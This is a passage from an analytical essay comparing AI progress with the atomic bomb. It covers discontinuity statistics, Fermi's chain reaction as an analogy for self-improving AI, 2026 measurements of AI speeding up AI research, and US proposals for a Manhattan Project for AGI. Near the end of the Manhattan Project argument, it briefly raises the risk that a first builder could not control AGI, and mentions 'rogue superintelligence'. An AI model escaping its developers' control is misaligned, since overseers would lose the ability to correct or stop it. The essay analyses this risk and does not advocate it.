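| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,300 |
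| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

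The atomic bomb was the second-largest jump in the collection, after the pyramid, so it is not a typical example of technological progress.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, or about 1% in a decade. These discontinuities accounted for 14% of total progress on average, even though the collection was assembled to find sudden jumps.

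These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked where people already suspected a jump. It therefore describes its figures as a loose upper bound on the general rate. The bound is only approximate, partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

It also applies to one measure at a time. Developers test AI on hundreds of benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and a jump in at least one of them is much more likely than a jump in a particular one. A forecaster who predicts "a discontinuity in AI" therefore has to name the measure in advance.

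Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave him four in 50, and he rounded this up to about 10%.

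Sempere also estimated how long the jumps took to come. The average wait was 88 years, excluding printing and counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. Multiplying that by the 10% of technologies that jump gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sempere mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia entry and his own sense of whether progress had been abrupt, and the "one third" was a guess. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies in detail and had found a large robust discontinuity in three. Wikipedia's editors may also favour inventions that changed the world quickly. For AI, Sempere raised his figure to 30%, though he said he had no principled way of making the adjustment.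 He put the chance of a jump at about 2% a year if AI is a technology that jumps.

The causes of the jumps may be more useful to someone thinking about AI than their frequency. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without a range of about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record for crossing speed jumped because it reflected sixteen years of improvement in aeroplanes all at once. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first plane, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of progress in ship speeds.

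AI could jump in the same way without any sudden change in the systems. If an AI system can do 95% of an accountant's work, an accountant must still do the rest, and the number of accountants it replaces might rise sharply once it can do all of the work. Someone watching the right trend could foresee such a jump, as Grace says of intercontinental missiles. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and any rocket with enough range to cross an ocean had to travel at thousands of miles an hour.

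### When the measure decides the answer

The atomic bomb was a sudden jump in explosive power relative to weight, but not relative to cost. Several other jumps in the survey depend just as much on the measure chosen. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while a ship took over a week. At the cable's rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so there was no jump for long messages.

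The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the record of British warships fits a hyperbola better, a curve that gets steeper until it becomes vertical at a definite date. If all ships followed that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The two estimates differ only because they assume different trends.

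A sceptic can conclude that anyone who searches long enough will find a measure that makes a jump disappear, but a determined researcher could also invent one that shows a jump. AI Impacts excluded contrived measures, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, but had no formal rule for choosing among the sensible ones.

AI Impacts sorted the trends in its survey by how closely each one followed what people wanted from the technology. Sixteen tracked a single desirable feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and 11 of those had a large discontinuity, counting the less robust ones. Six came closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of them had one. Six trends is a small sample, and the researchers did not choose the trends at random. Still, the pattern is plausible because engineers can push one feature far ahead by giving up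 others. The Paris Gun, for example, shot higher than any earlier gun, but it fired a small shell and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

People who expect sudden AI progress can reasonably reply that the atomic bomb changed world politics suddenly, whatever the trend in dollars per ton, because one plane could destroy a city. A gradual trend can also be abrupt for the people it affects. European ships improved over centuries, but for the Aztecs they arrived all at once. This reply is right about consequences, so smooth progress in AI would not guarantee a smooth effect on society. But it does not help predict whether AI's abilities will jump.

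### The chain reaction in the Chicago pile

People often confuse three kinds of suddenness in the atomic bomb's history. Physicists went from discovering fission to testing a bomb in under seven years. That bomb was thousands of times more powerful by weight than earlier explosives. Inside it, a chain reaction grew from almost nothing to an explosion in a fraction of a second. Any one of these could have happened without the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with AI is about the chain reaction.

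Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes Fermi's Chicago reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite layers. Its behaviour depended on the neutron multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, unless an outside source keeps supplying neutrons, and grows by itself if k is above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

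A tiny difference in k has a large effect over many generations. If k is 0.9994, each generation of fissions is 0.06% smaller than the one before, and the reaction halves in about 1,155 generations. If k is 1.0006, the reaction doubles in the same number. After ten times as many generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about a thousandth of its size and the second has grown about a thousandfold.

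On the day of the first run, the team drew the last control rod out of the pile in steps. At first, the recorded radiation rose and levelled off after each step. In the afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would keep climbing. The pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

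The parallel is with an AI system that does AI research. Each improvement makes the system a better researcher, which may lead to further improvements. The process fades if k, the average number of further improvements of the same size that each one leads to, is below 1, and sustains itself if k is above 1. A small improvement in the system could be enough to move k past 1. On this view, years of modest gains are a poor guide to what happens after that.

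Yudkowsky calls the analogy between a nuclear chain reaction and self-improving AI inexact. Every fission is alike, so physicists can calculate how fast a reactor's output will grow. A programmer cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, so each new improvement needs a new idea. Self-improving AI would therefore not grow at a smooth, predictable rate, though he thinks an observer looking at the process on a large enough scale could still ask what its average k was, meaning how many further improvements each improvement led to.

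A reader replied that the story supports the opposite conclusion, because Fermi expected something dramatic at layer 57 on the basis of a precise and well-tested theory, and nobody has one for AI. This is a strong objection to using the pile as evidence that AI will take off. The pile shows that a process can cross a threshold with little warning to an untrained observer, but it doesn't show whether AI research has such a threshold or how close it is.

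The atomic bomb was so much stronger than ordinary explosives because it used energy from the nucleus instead of from chemical bonds. Nuclear energy is vastly greater for the same mass, and nothing in nature lies between the two. The chain reaction does not explain the jump in explosive power, as Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, because ordinary explosives also work by chain reaction. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

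She considers whether the need for a critical mass of material may have contributed to the jump, since perhaps engineers could not build a weak atomic bomb first and improve it step by step. But nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until the discovery of fission. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger from then until 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The energy gap therefore explains nearly all of the jump, with very little due to the critical mass threshold.

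Grace's argument seems sound, so people who use the bomb to predict a leap to AGI need to identify an equivalent of nuclear energy in AI, a resource far richer than the one developers use now, with no intermediate steps between the two. They could point to AI systems that do research, because developers could run millions of copies. But that is the argument from self-improvement again, and it has to be supported by evidence about AI research.

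In 2020 Grace listed other features that might have contributed to the bomb's jump, including a huge increase in spending and physicists' late understanding that a bomb was possible, which came only when it was already worth pursuing on a vast scale. Spending on AI has also increased hugely, though companies have raised it over many years. The second feature fits AI less well, since researchers have been aiming at human-level AI since 1956.

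### Whether AI has advanced in jumps

AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress in either of the two AI trends it surveyed. The first was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The second was image recognition, where the researchers examined the 2012 competition win of AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, but had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

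Much better data now exist for language models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. That is a large acceleration, but AI Impacts' method is designed to detect a single step far above the trend.

Epoch AI's list of scores can be used to look for sudden jumps in AI. GPT-4, which many people remember as a leap, scored 125.8 in March 2023, against 118.6 for GPT-3.5 a year earlier. That gain of 7.2 points was slightly below the trend, though the early scores are very uncertain. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, against 136.4 for o1-mini three months before. At the old rate of 8 points a year, that gain would have taken nearly nine months. It took just over three, so the jump was equivalent to less than six months of extra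 progress.

Nothing on the list from GPT-4 to the end of 2025 comes close to a ten-year discontinuity, and AI has been improving so fast that it hardly could. At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump would need 150 points at once, more than twice the distance between Meta's LLaMA-7B, released in February 2023, and the best model of November 2025. Measuring jumps in years of past progress can make a very large advance in AI look small, while a two-metre increase in the height of a cathedral looks enormous if builders had been adding almost nothing for centuries. Three years of AI progress arriving overnight would fail AI Impacts' test but would still be alarming.

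The list also has the usual problem of choosing a measure. Epoch AI acknowledges that no single objective measure of long-term AI progress exists. Statistical assumptions determine the spacing of points on its index, much as they do for IQ, so a point is not a fixed quantity of ability, and a curve that bends on this scale might be straight on another.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the later ones. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

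The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts and no outside tools, and the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The other three measures relied mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models directly on such problems. AI may have improved more smoothly at work that is harder to check.

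The arrival of reasoning models looks more like the discovery of new superconductors in the 1980s than like the atomic bomb. The highest known temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before researchers found a new family of ceramics, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The discovery also brought an immediate jump, but the faster rate raised the temperature more over time.

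Results from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, fit the same pattern. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. According to Globaia, this rose from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, or about 15 doublings in seven years, although METR considers figures above 16 hours less reliable. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's updated figures, puts recent growth at a factor of ten per year, up from 3.3. The agreement with Epoch AI's index is reassuring, but both depend on the kinds of task that developers train for, so they could share a bias.

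Frequent releases by competing companies also keep the steps small. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. The lead then changed 17 times, and a typical model held it for about seven weeks. A single secret project could have revealed all of that progress at once, as the Manhattan Project did.

Revenue comes closer to measuring what AI is worth to its users. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so growth in the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company's growth rate had risen.

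The closest recent case to a sudden jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the index, it scored roughly eight points above the company's model from two months earlier, a gain that used to take about six months. By AI Impacts' method, that is a discontinuity of four months. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance, so this was not a chain reaction in which AI speeds up its own development. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend.

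Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development came in November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

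Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, Anthropic's own figures point in the same direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

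AI now helps to improve AI, as the comparison with the pile requires, but a faster pace does not show that k has passed 1. When Fermi moved the rod in the morning, with the pile still below the threshold, his pen also climbed each time and then levelled off. AI assistance could likewise raise the pace of research to a new level where it stays, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. In an informal poll in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

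In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed for METR an economic model of whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. A single year of faster progress could occur whether or not the feedback is self-sustaining. If it is, the pace should keep rising without further increases in staff or computing power. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year.

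## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI, 2024–2026

By 2024 companies were already spending heavily to build AGI. Some people thought the United States government should take charge of the work, or at least pay for it, as it had for the bomb. Martin and Halina reported in 2019 that two American computer scientists, Oren Etzioni and Ron Brachman, had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. The two best-known versions, a former OpenAI researcher's prediction and a commission's recommendation to Congress, date from 2024.

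### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on AGI, in June 2024. In *The Project*, the essay on the government's role, he predicts that the national security agencies will end up in charge of building superintelligence. The leading AI companies would merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He ends the essay with "See you in the desert, friends", an allusion to Los Alamos.

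He does not expect the government to nationalise the companies, though he says it might. He thinks they would more likely work for it as contractors, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, perhaps in a joint venture with the firms that run the big data centres. He acknowledges that private firms would then have a larger role than they do in nuclear weapons, where they may build components but never hold a finished bomb. He also wants more oversight than in the 1940s, when even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the AGI project's key officials.

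Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet he also argues that a government project is the only sane option. One of his main reasons is that he doubts a private company could keep a trained model's weights from Chinese intelligence. The weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He also thinks superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world, so no chief executive should command it. And he expects competing companies to skimp on safety, whereas a single project with a clear lead could stop for a few months to check its work. Although he is not confident that the government would do this well, he is confident that start-ups would do it worse.

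His proposals for dealing with other countries draw on nuclear diplomacy. Democracies could pool their work, as Britain and the United States did under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. They could then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for not building their own, roughly the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Aschenbrenner also uses the bomb to explain how the government would come to take AGI seriously. Officials were slow to act on Einstein's letter, but moved quickly once most of the scientists believed a bomb was feasible. He sees a similar pattern in early 2020, when American politicians played down Covid and then, within weeks, shut down the country and appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects the government to respond to AI in the same way, perhaps after an AI system hacks something critical or somebody discovers Chinese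 spies inside an AI company.

The pattern of a slow government suddenly acting is hard to test, because a government that is about to act can look the same as one that never will. In early 1940, nobody could have distinguished the Uranium Committee from the many committees that achieve nothing. Two cases in which a slow government suddenly acted do not show how often such governments fail to act.

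His dates are easier to check.

| Period | What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; by April 2026 the best model could complete about half of tasks that take a person 17 hours |
| 2026–2027 | Washington grows alarmed and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | The government has asked for early access to new models and set up a task force to coordinate its work on AI |
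| Late 2026 to 2028 | The labs merge, the core team moves to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster goes up | The labs are still competitors, and the government has announced no such project |
| 2028–2030 | AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence follows | Not yet due |

So far his predictions about AI's capabilities have been more accurate than his predictions about the government's response. Officials have asked to inspect companies' models, but the companies still decide what to build. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September executives from the major AI companies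 met Trump and signed an accord calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

Aschenbrenner could still be right, because his window runs to the end of 2028 and he committed himself only to "some form of government AGI project", which could cover a large defence contract. The merged lab, the secure site and the trillion-dollar cluster are a better test, because people could agree on whether they existed.

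### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally proposed that Congress set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to AGI. The proposal is the first of ten recommendations that the Commission singled out as the most important of the 32 in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on how economic relations with China affect national security, and its twelve members approved the report unanimously.

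The Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher and closer to what most writers call superintelligence. A system that did every kind of mental work about as well as an ordinary practitioner would meet only the first. Congress would have to know which one it was funding, because the second could take years longer. *Two Loops*, the Commission's March 2026 paper on China's open AI models, still cited the 2024 definition.

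It recommends two specific steps. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years, and the money to pay leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to work towards AGI. Congress usually appropriates money one year at a time, but a company that has to build a power supply and a data centre wants a longer commitment. The programme would run through private firms, much as the Manhattan Project relied on contractors such as DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

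The other step is for the secretary of defense to give AI-related items a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority levels in the system that the government uses to direct industrial production for defence. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so the AGI programme would get chips or electrical transformers first if they were scarce. The Commission copied this method from the Manhattan Project, for which Groves obtained a similar top rating in September 1942, within days of taking charge.

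The Commission bases its case for urgency on competition with China. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its report, it argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, especially where the first mover has an advantage. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's judgement that the two countries are "neck and neck", but that judgement covers critical and emerging technologies in general. On AI, the Commission thought the United States led in most of the ingredients, which include computing power, algorithms and data, but warned that China was advancing rapidly and had shown some ability to innovate around export controls. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reports that one commissioner,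 Jacob Helberg, drew attention to China's progress towards AGI, and notes that the Commission offered no specific funding plan.

This is evidence that the United States had a lead and could lose it, but it does little to show whether a government programme would reach AGI sooner than the companies would on their own. The recommendation includes no cost, target date or estimate of the time saved. The only reason given to think the programme would work is the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

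### The argument, premise by premise

Aschenbrenner and the Commission differ in emphasis, but they share an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. AGI would give a decisive advantage to whichever country had it first.
2. A rival, in practice China, may get it first.
3. A concentrated effort backed by the state would bring AGI sooner than companies working separately.
4. The Manhattan Project shows that such efforts work.

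The conclusion is that the United States should start a Manhattan Project for AGI. The fourth premise is evidence for the third, and the bomb's history matters most there.

It also bears on the first premise, though not all of it helps the advocates. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This monopoly did not let the Americans keep the Soviets out of eastern Europe or stop them from building their own bomb, so being first can matter a great deal without being decisive. Aschenbrenner would answer that AGI is different, because AI systems doing AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. He may be right, but the history of the 1940s can't confirm a claim about how AI improves.

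The second premise depends on what China is doing now, which critics dispute. The bomb's history cannot settle it.

The history gives the third premise real support. Heavy spending after September 1942 produced a tested weapon in under three years, which is evidence that a government can speed up a technology. But the premise depends on how a state programme compares with the companies. In 1942 no company was going to build an atomic bomb, so almost all the government's spending was additional. Several companies are now building AGI as fast as they can. A programme that paid them to carry on would save much less time than one that started something new, and the Manhattan Project provides no basis for estimating how much it would save.

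Aschenbrenner's second argument does not rely on speed. He thinks the companies might well reach superintelligence by themselves, but that China would steal it and only the government could prevent the theft. The bomb's history weakens this argument, because Soviet spies got the Manhattan Project's key ideas despite its military guards, vetting, censorship and remote sites. A defender could fairly reply that the security still did some good, and that AI companies protect their secrets far less well than Groves did. But AGI would also be easier to exploit once stolen. A country that stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run them, whereas the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use what its spies had learned, and did not explode a bomb until four years after the Trinity test.

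The argument also needs the premise that whoever builds AGI first will be able to control it, which neither version of the list above includes. If they can't, building it first might be a disaster rather than an advantage. Nobody in 1945 had to ask whether an atomic bomb would obey, because a bomb has no aims. Aschenbrenner counts rogue superintelligence among the dangers his Project would have to manage, but the Commission's recommendation does not mention it.

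### What the government did next

The phrase spread quickly. In February 2025, while two of the commissioners were discussing their proposal with Axios (2025), the new energy secretary, Chris Wright, made the same comparison on a visit to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee laboratory that began as part of the Manhattan Project. He told reporters that AI was "hitting critical mass" and called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) gives his official statement: "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project".

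The event he had come for was much more modest. More than a thousand scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying out AI models on their own research problems and giving feedback to the companies that made them. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reported that the department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to supply AI. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reports that Wright later posted, "The AI race is the second Manhattan project". Here he was comparing the Manhattan Project to the race itself, which private companies were already running.

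In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an order issued on 24 November 2025, Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Department of Energy to build a computing platform combining the government's scientific data, its supercomputers, and AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges for the platform, and 270 days to try to demonstrate it on one of them. The programme's stated goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025).

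The order never mentions AGI. The closest it comes is a promise of "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which could be stretched to include an AGI programme. The AI models it describes are tools for particular sciences, and the rest of the order concerns how to use them, so a physicist who used one to design a better magnet would fully serve the order's purpose.

The order didn't provide any money either. The work depended on congressional appropriations, and Scientific American pointed out that Trump had set no budget at a time of massive cuts to federal research grants. Roosevelt's officials had also begun with very little money, so the lack of funding alone would not rule out a later Manhattan Project.

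Larger sums followed in July 2026. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the science adviser Michael Kratsios announced commitments from more than 15 agencies, which would contribute data and research facilities as well as grants. On the same day, the Department of Energy named the first 278 projects, which it had selected from more than 5,000 applications. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, puts the available research funding at about $293 million, or roughly $1 million a project if spread evenly. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, mistakenly describes the $5 billion as paying for these projects.

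Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The biggest is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. These sums were provisional because the Department of Energy had chosen the teams only for negotiations and could still withdraw (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026).

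In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of US GDP. The same share of today's GDP, which is more than $30 trillion, would be over $120 billion. The agencies' $5 billion, for which the White House gave no time period, is less than a twentieth of that. Partners outside the government had promised at least $800 million more, according to the Department of Energy (2026), but the total would still be only about a twentieth.

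The Genesis Mission's list of challenges is the best guide to what its money is for. The White House described 18 of them in July, including the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer, the electricity grid, quantum computers, and 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. None is to build AGI. The closest are plans for more efficient chips, partly for AI, and for laboratories that run experiments automatically. The mission is more closely connected with the atomic bomb than with AGI, since three of the 18 challenges concern nuclear weapons: one would speed up the design and testing of weapon parts, another would qualify new materials for the stockpile, and the third would trace nuclear debris to its source.

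It also works in the open. The Department of Energy has signed a $1 billion partnership with Japan and is releasing models with open weights, which anyone can download. This is a sensible way to help scientists, but it would defeat the purpose of Aschenbrenner's Project, which is meant to keep the technology from China.

### "Super Intelligence" in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name sounded far more like the Commission's goal. Trump had tried it out at the United Nations the week before and then polled his followers on social media, who preferred it to "superior intelligence" by 65% to 35%.

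The order changes very little except the terminology. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human-set goals, so a program that suggests films would qualify. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. In early December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still saying "AI" and that people were still unsure what the new term meant.

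The renaming makes official statements easy to misread. The government's website for the policy, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists initiatives most of which began before the new name: the Genesis Mission, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI technology, training for schoolchildren and teachers, and a competition for students. But it opens with the claim that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", which someone who knew the term from Aschenbrenner would take as the announcement of his Project.

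The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, sounds like the most likely candidate for a crash programme, but its announced duties do not include building an AI system. Xinhua describes a task force that coordinates federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and handles the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its direct line to the president resembles Groves's, and the choice of an intelligence chief to lead it fits Aschenbrenner's prediction about the national security agencies. The other officials Trump named run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office.

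These initiatives draw on the Manhattan Project's prestige, but none is a programme to build AGI, and no official has the job of building it. Wright used "Manhattan Project 2" to describe a race between companies and countries, the Genesis Mission applies AI to science, and the autumn measures rename AI and coordinate policy on it. The data-centre permits may well help companies reach AGI sooner.

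A secret programme remains possible, since the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people without most of Congress knowing about it. A programme on the scale Aschenbrenner has in mind would be harder to hide, because a trillion-dollar cluster needs chips from a few manufacturers and the output of many power stations. He also expects that Congress would have to approve the money.

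## First objection: the bomb was a specified target

If Congress funded a Manhattan Project for AGI, it would have to specify what it was buying. In 2019 the historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that nobody can yet do this. They describe the bomb as a complicated but clear problem. Enough of the right kind of atom in a small enough space will explode, so the engineers had to work out how to pack the atoms together. When the Trinity test succeeded, everyone on the project knew it. AI researchers, by contrast, do not agree on how they would tell that they had built AGI. Martin and Halina add that people who study animal minds also still argue over what counts as general intelligence and how to test for it.

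The objection covers two things a target can have. One is a test for success, which people can use to check whether they have finished. The other is a list of sub-problems to work on, and solving all of them produces the thing people want. Alchemists had reliable tests for gold but no such list, so they could not say what to try next. A school syllabus is a list without a test, because a pupil can finish all of it while the teachers still disagree about whether the pupil is educated.

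### What Los Alamos knew in 1943

The bomb's developers knew what would count as success before they had a laboratory. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber opened his introductory lectures at Los Alamos by telling the first arrivals that they were there to make a practical military weapon, a bomb that released its energy through a chain reaction of fast neutrons. Before the Trinity test, the scientists bet on the size of the explosion, with guesses from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. They could bet despite such different expectations because they all knew what they would be measuring.

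The bomb's developers also knew most of the problems they had to solve. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a paper on how to tell when AGI is within reach of a crash programme, Levin and Maas (2020) write that the scientific roadmap for nuclear weapons had become clear by 1942. Their examples of sub-problems include enriching uranium, metallurgy and explosive lenses. Martin and Halina name three: separating enough uranium-235, making enough plutonium, and getting the plutonium to detonate properly.

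Both lists benefit from hindsight. Nobody at Los Alamos was working on explosive lenses in 1942, because nobody knew that the bomb would need them. The plan for plutonium was a gun that would fire one piece into another to exceed the critical mass. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than earlier samples, because it contained plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split without being hit. A stray neutron would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with a tiny fraction of its intended force. No practical gun could fire fast enough to prevent this.

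Oppenheimer abandoned the gun design for plutonium in July 1944 and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which shaped explosives focus their blast to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. A year later an implosion bomb exploded at Trinity. The laboratory kept the gun design for uranium, and the scientists trusted it enough that it was used on Hiroshima without a test.

The 1943 list contained a serious mistake, and the project still succeeded within a year of correcting it. Defenders of the comparison with AGI can fairly argue from this that a government doesn't need a complete plan before it starts spending. But the test for success stayed the same throughout. The physicists could reject the plutonium gun without building one, because they could calculate from the rate of stray neutrons that it would fizzle. An AI company can also drop one design for another, but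 it would still have to decide whether the new system was AGI.

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought researchers could describe what AGI would be able to do, but not the mechanism that would make it work. That description gives a rough test for AGI but no list of what must be built, and six years later the test is still rough.

### Six answers to one question

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The society, which runs a research conference on AGI, reviewed the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game and found none that is generally accepted.

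The table compares Huang and Brockman's verdict with what better-known definitions imply. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quotes OpenAI's definition. Legg's two grades come from The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports Hassabis's definition and his "Einstein Test". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave Congress the strictest definition.

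| Whose definition | What the system has to do | Do the systems of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Brockman | Not stated | Yes, they say |
| OpenAI | Work with high autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work | Disputed |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | Not yet, going by Legg's own forecast |
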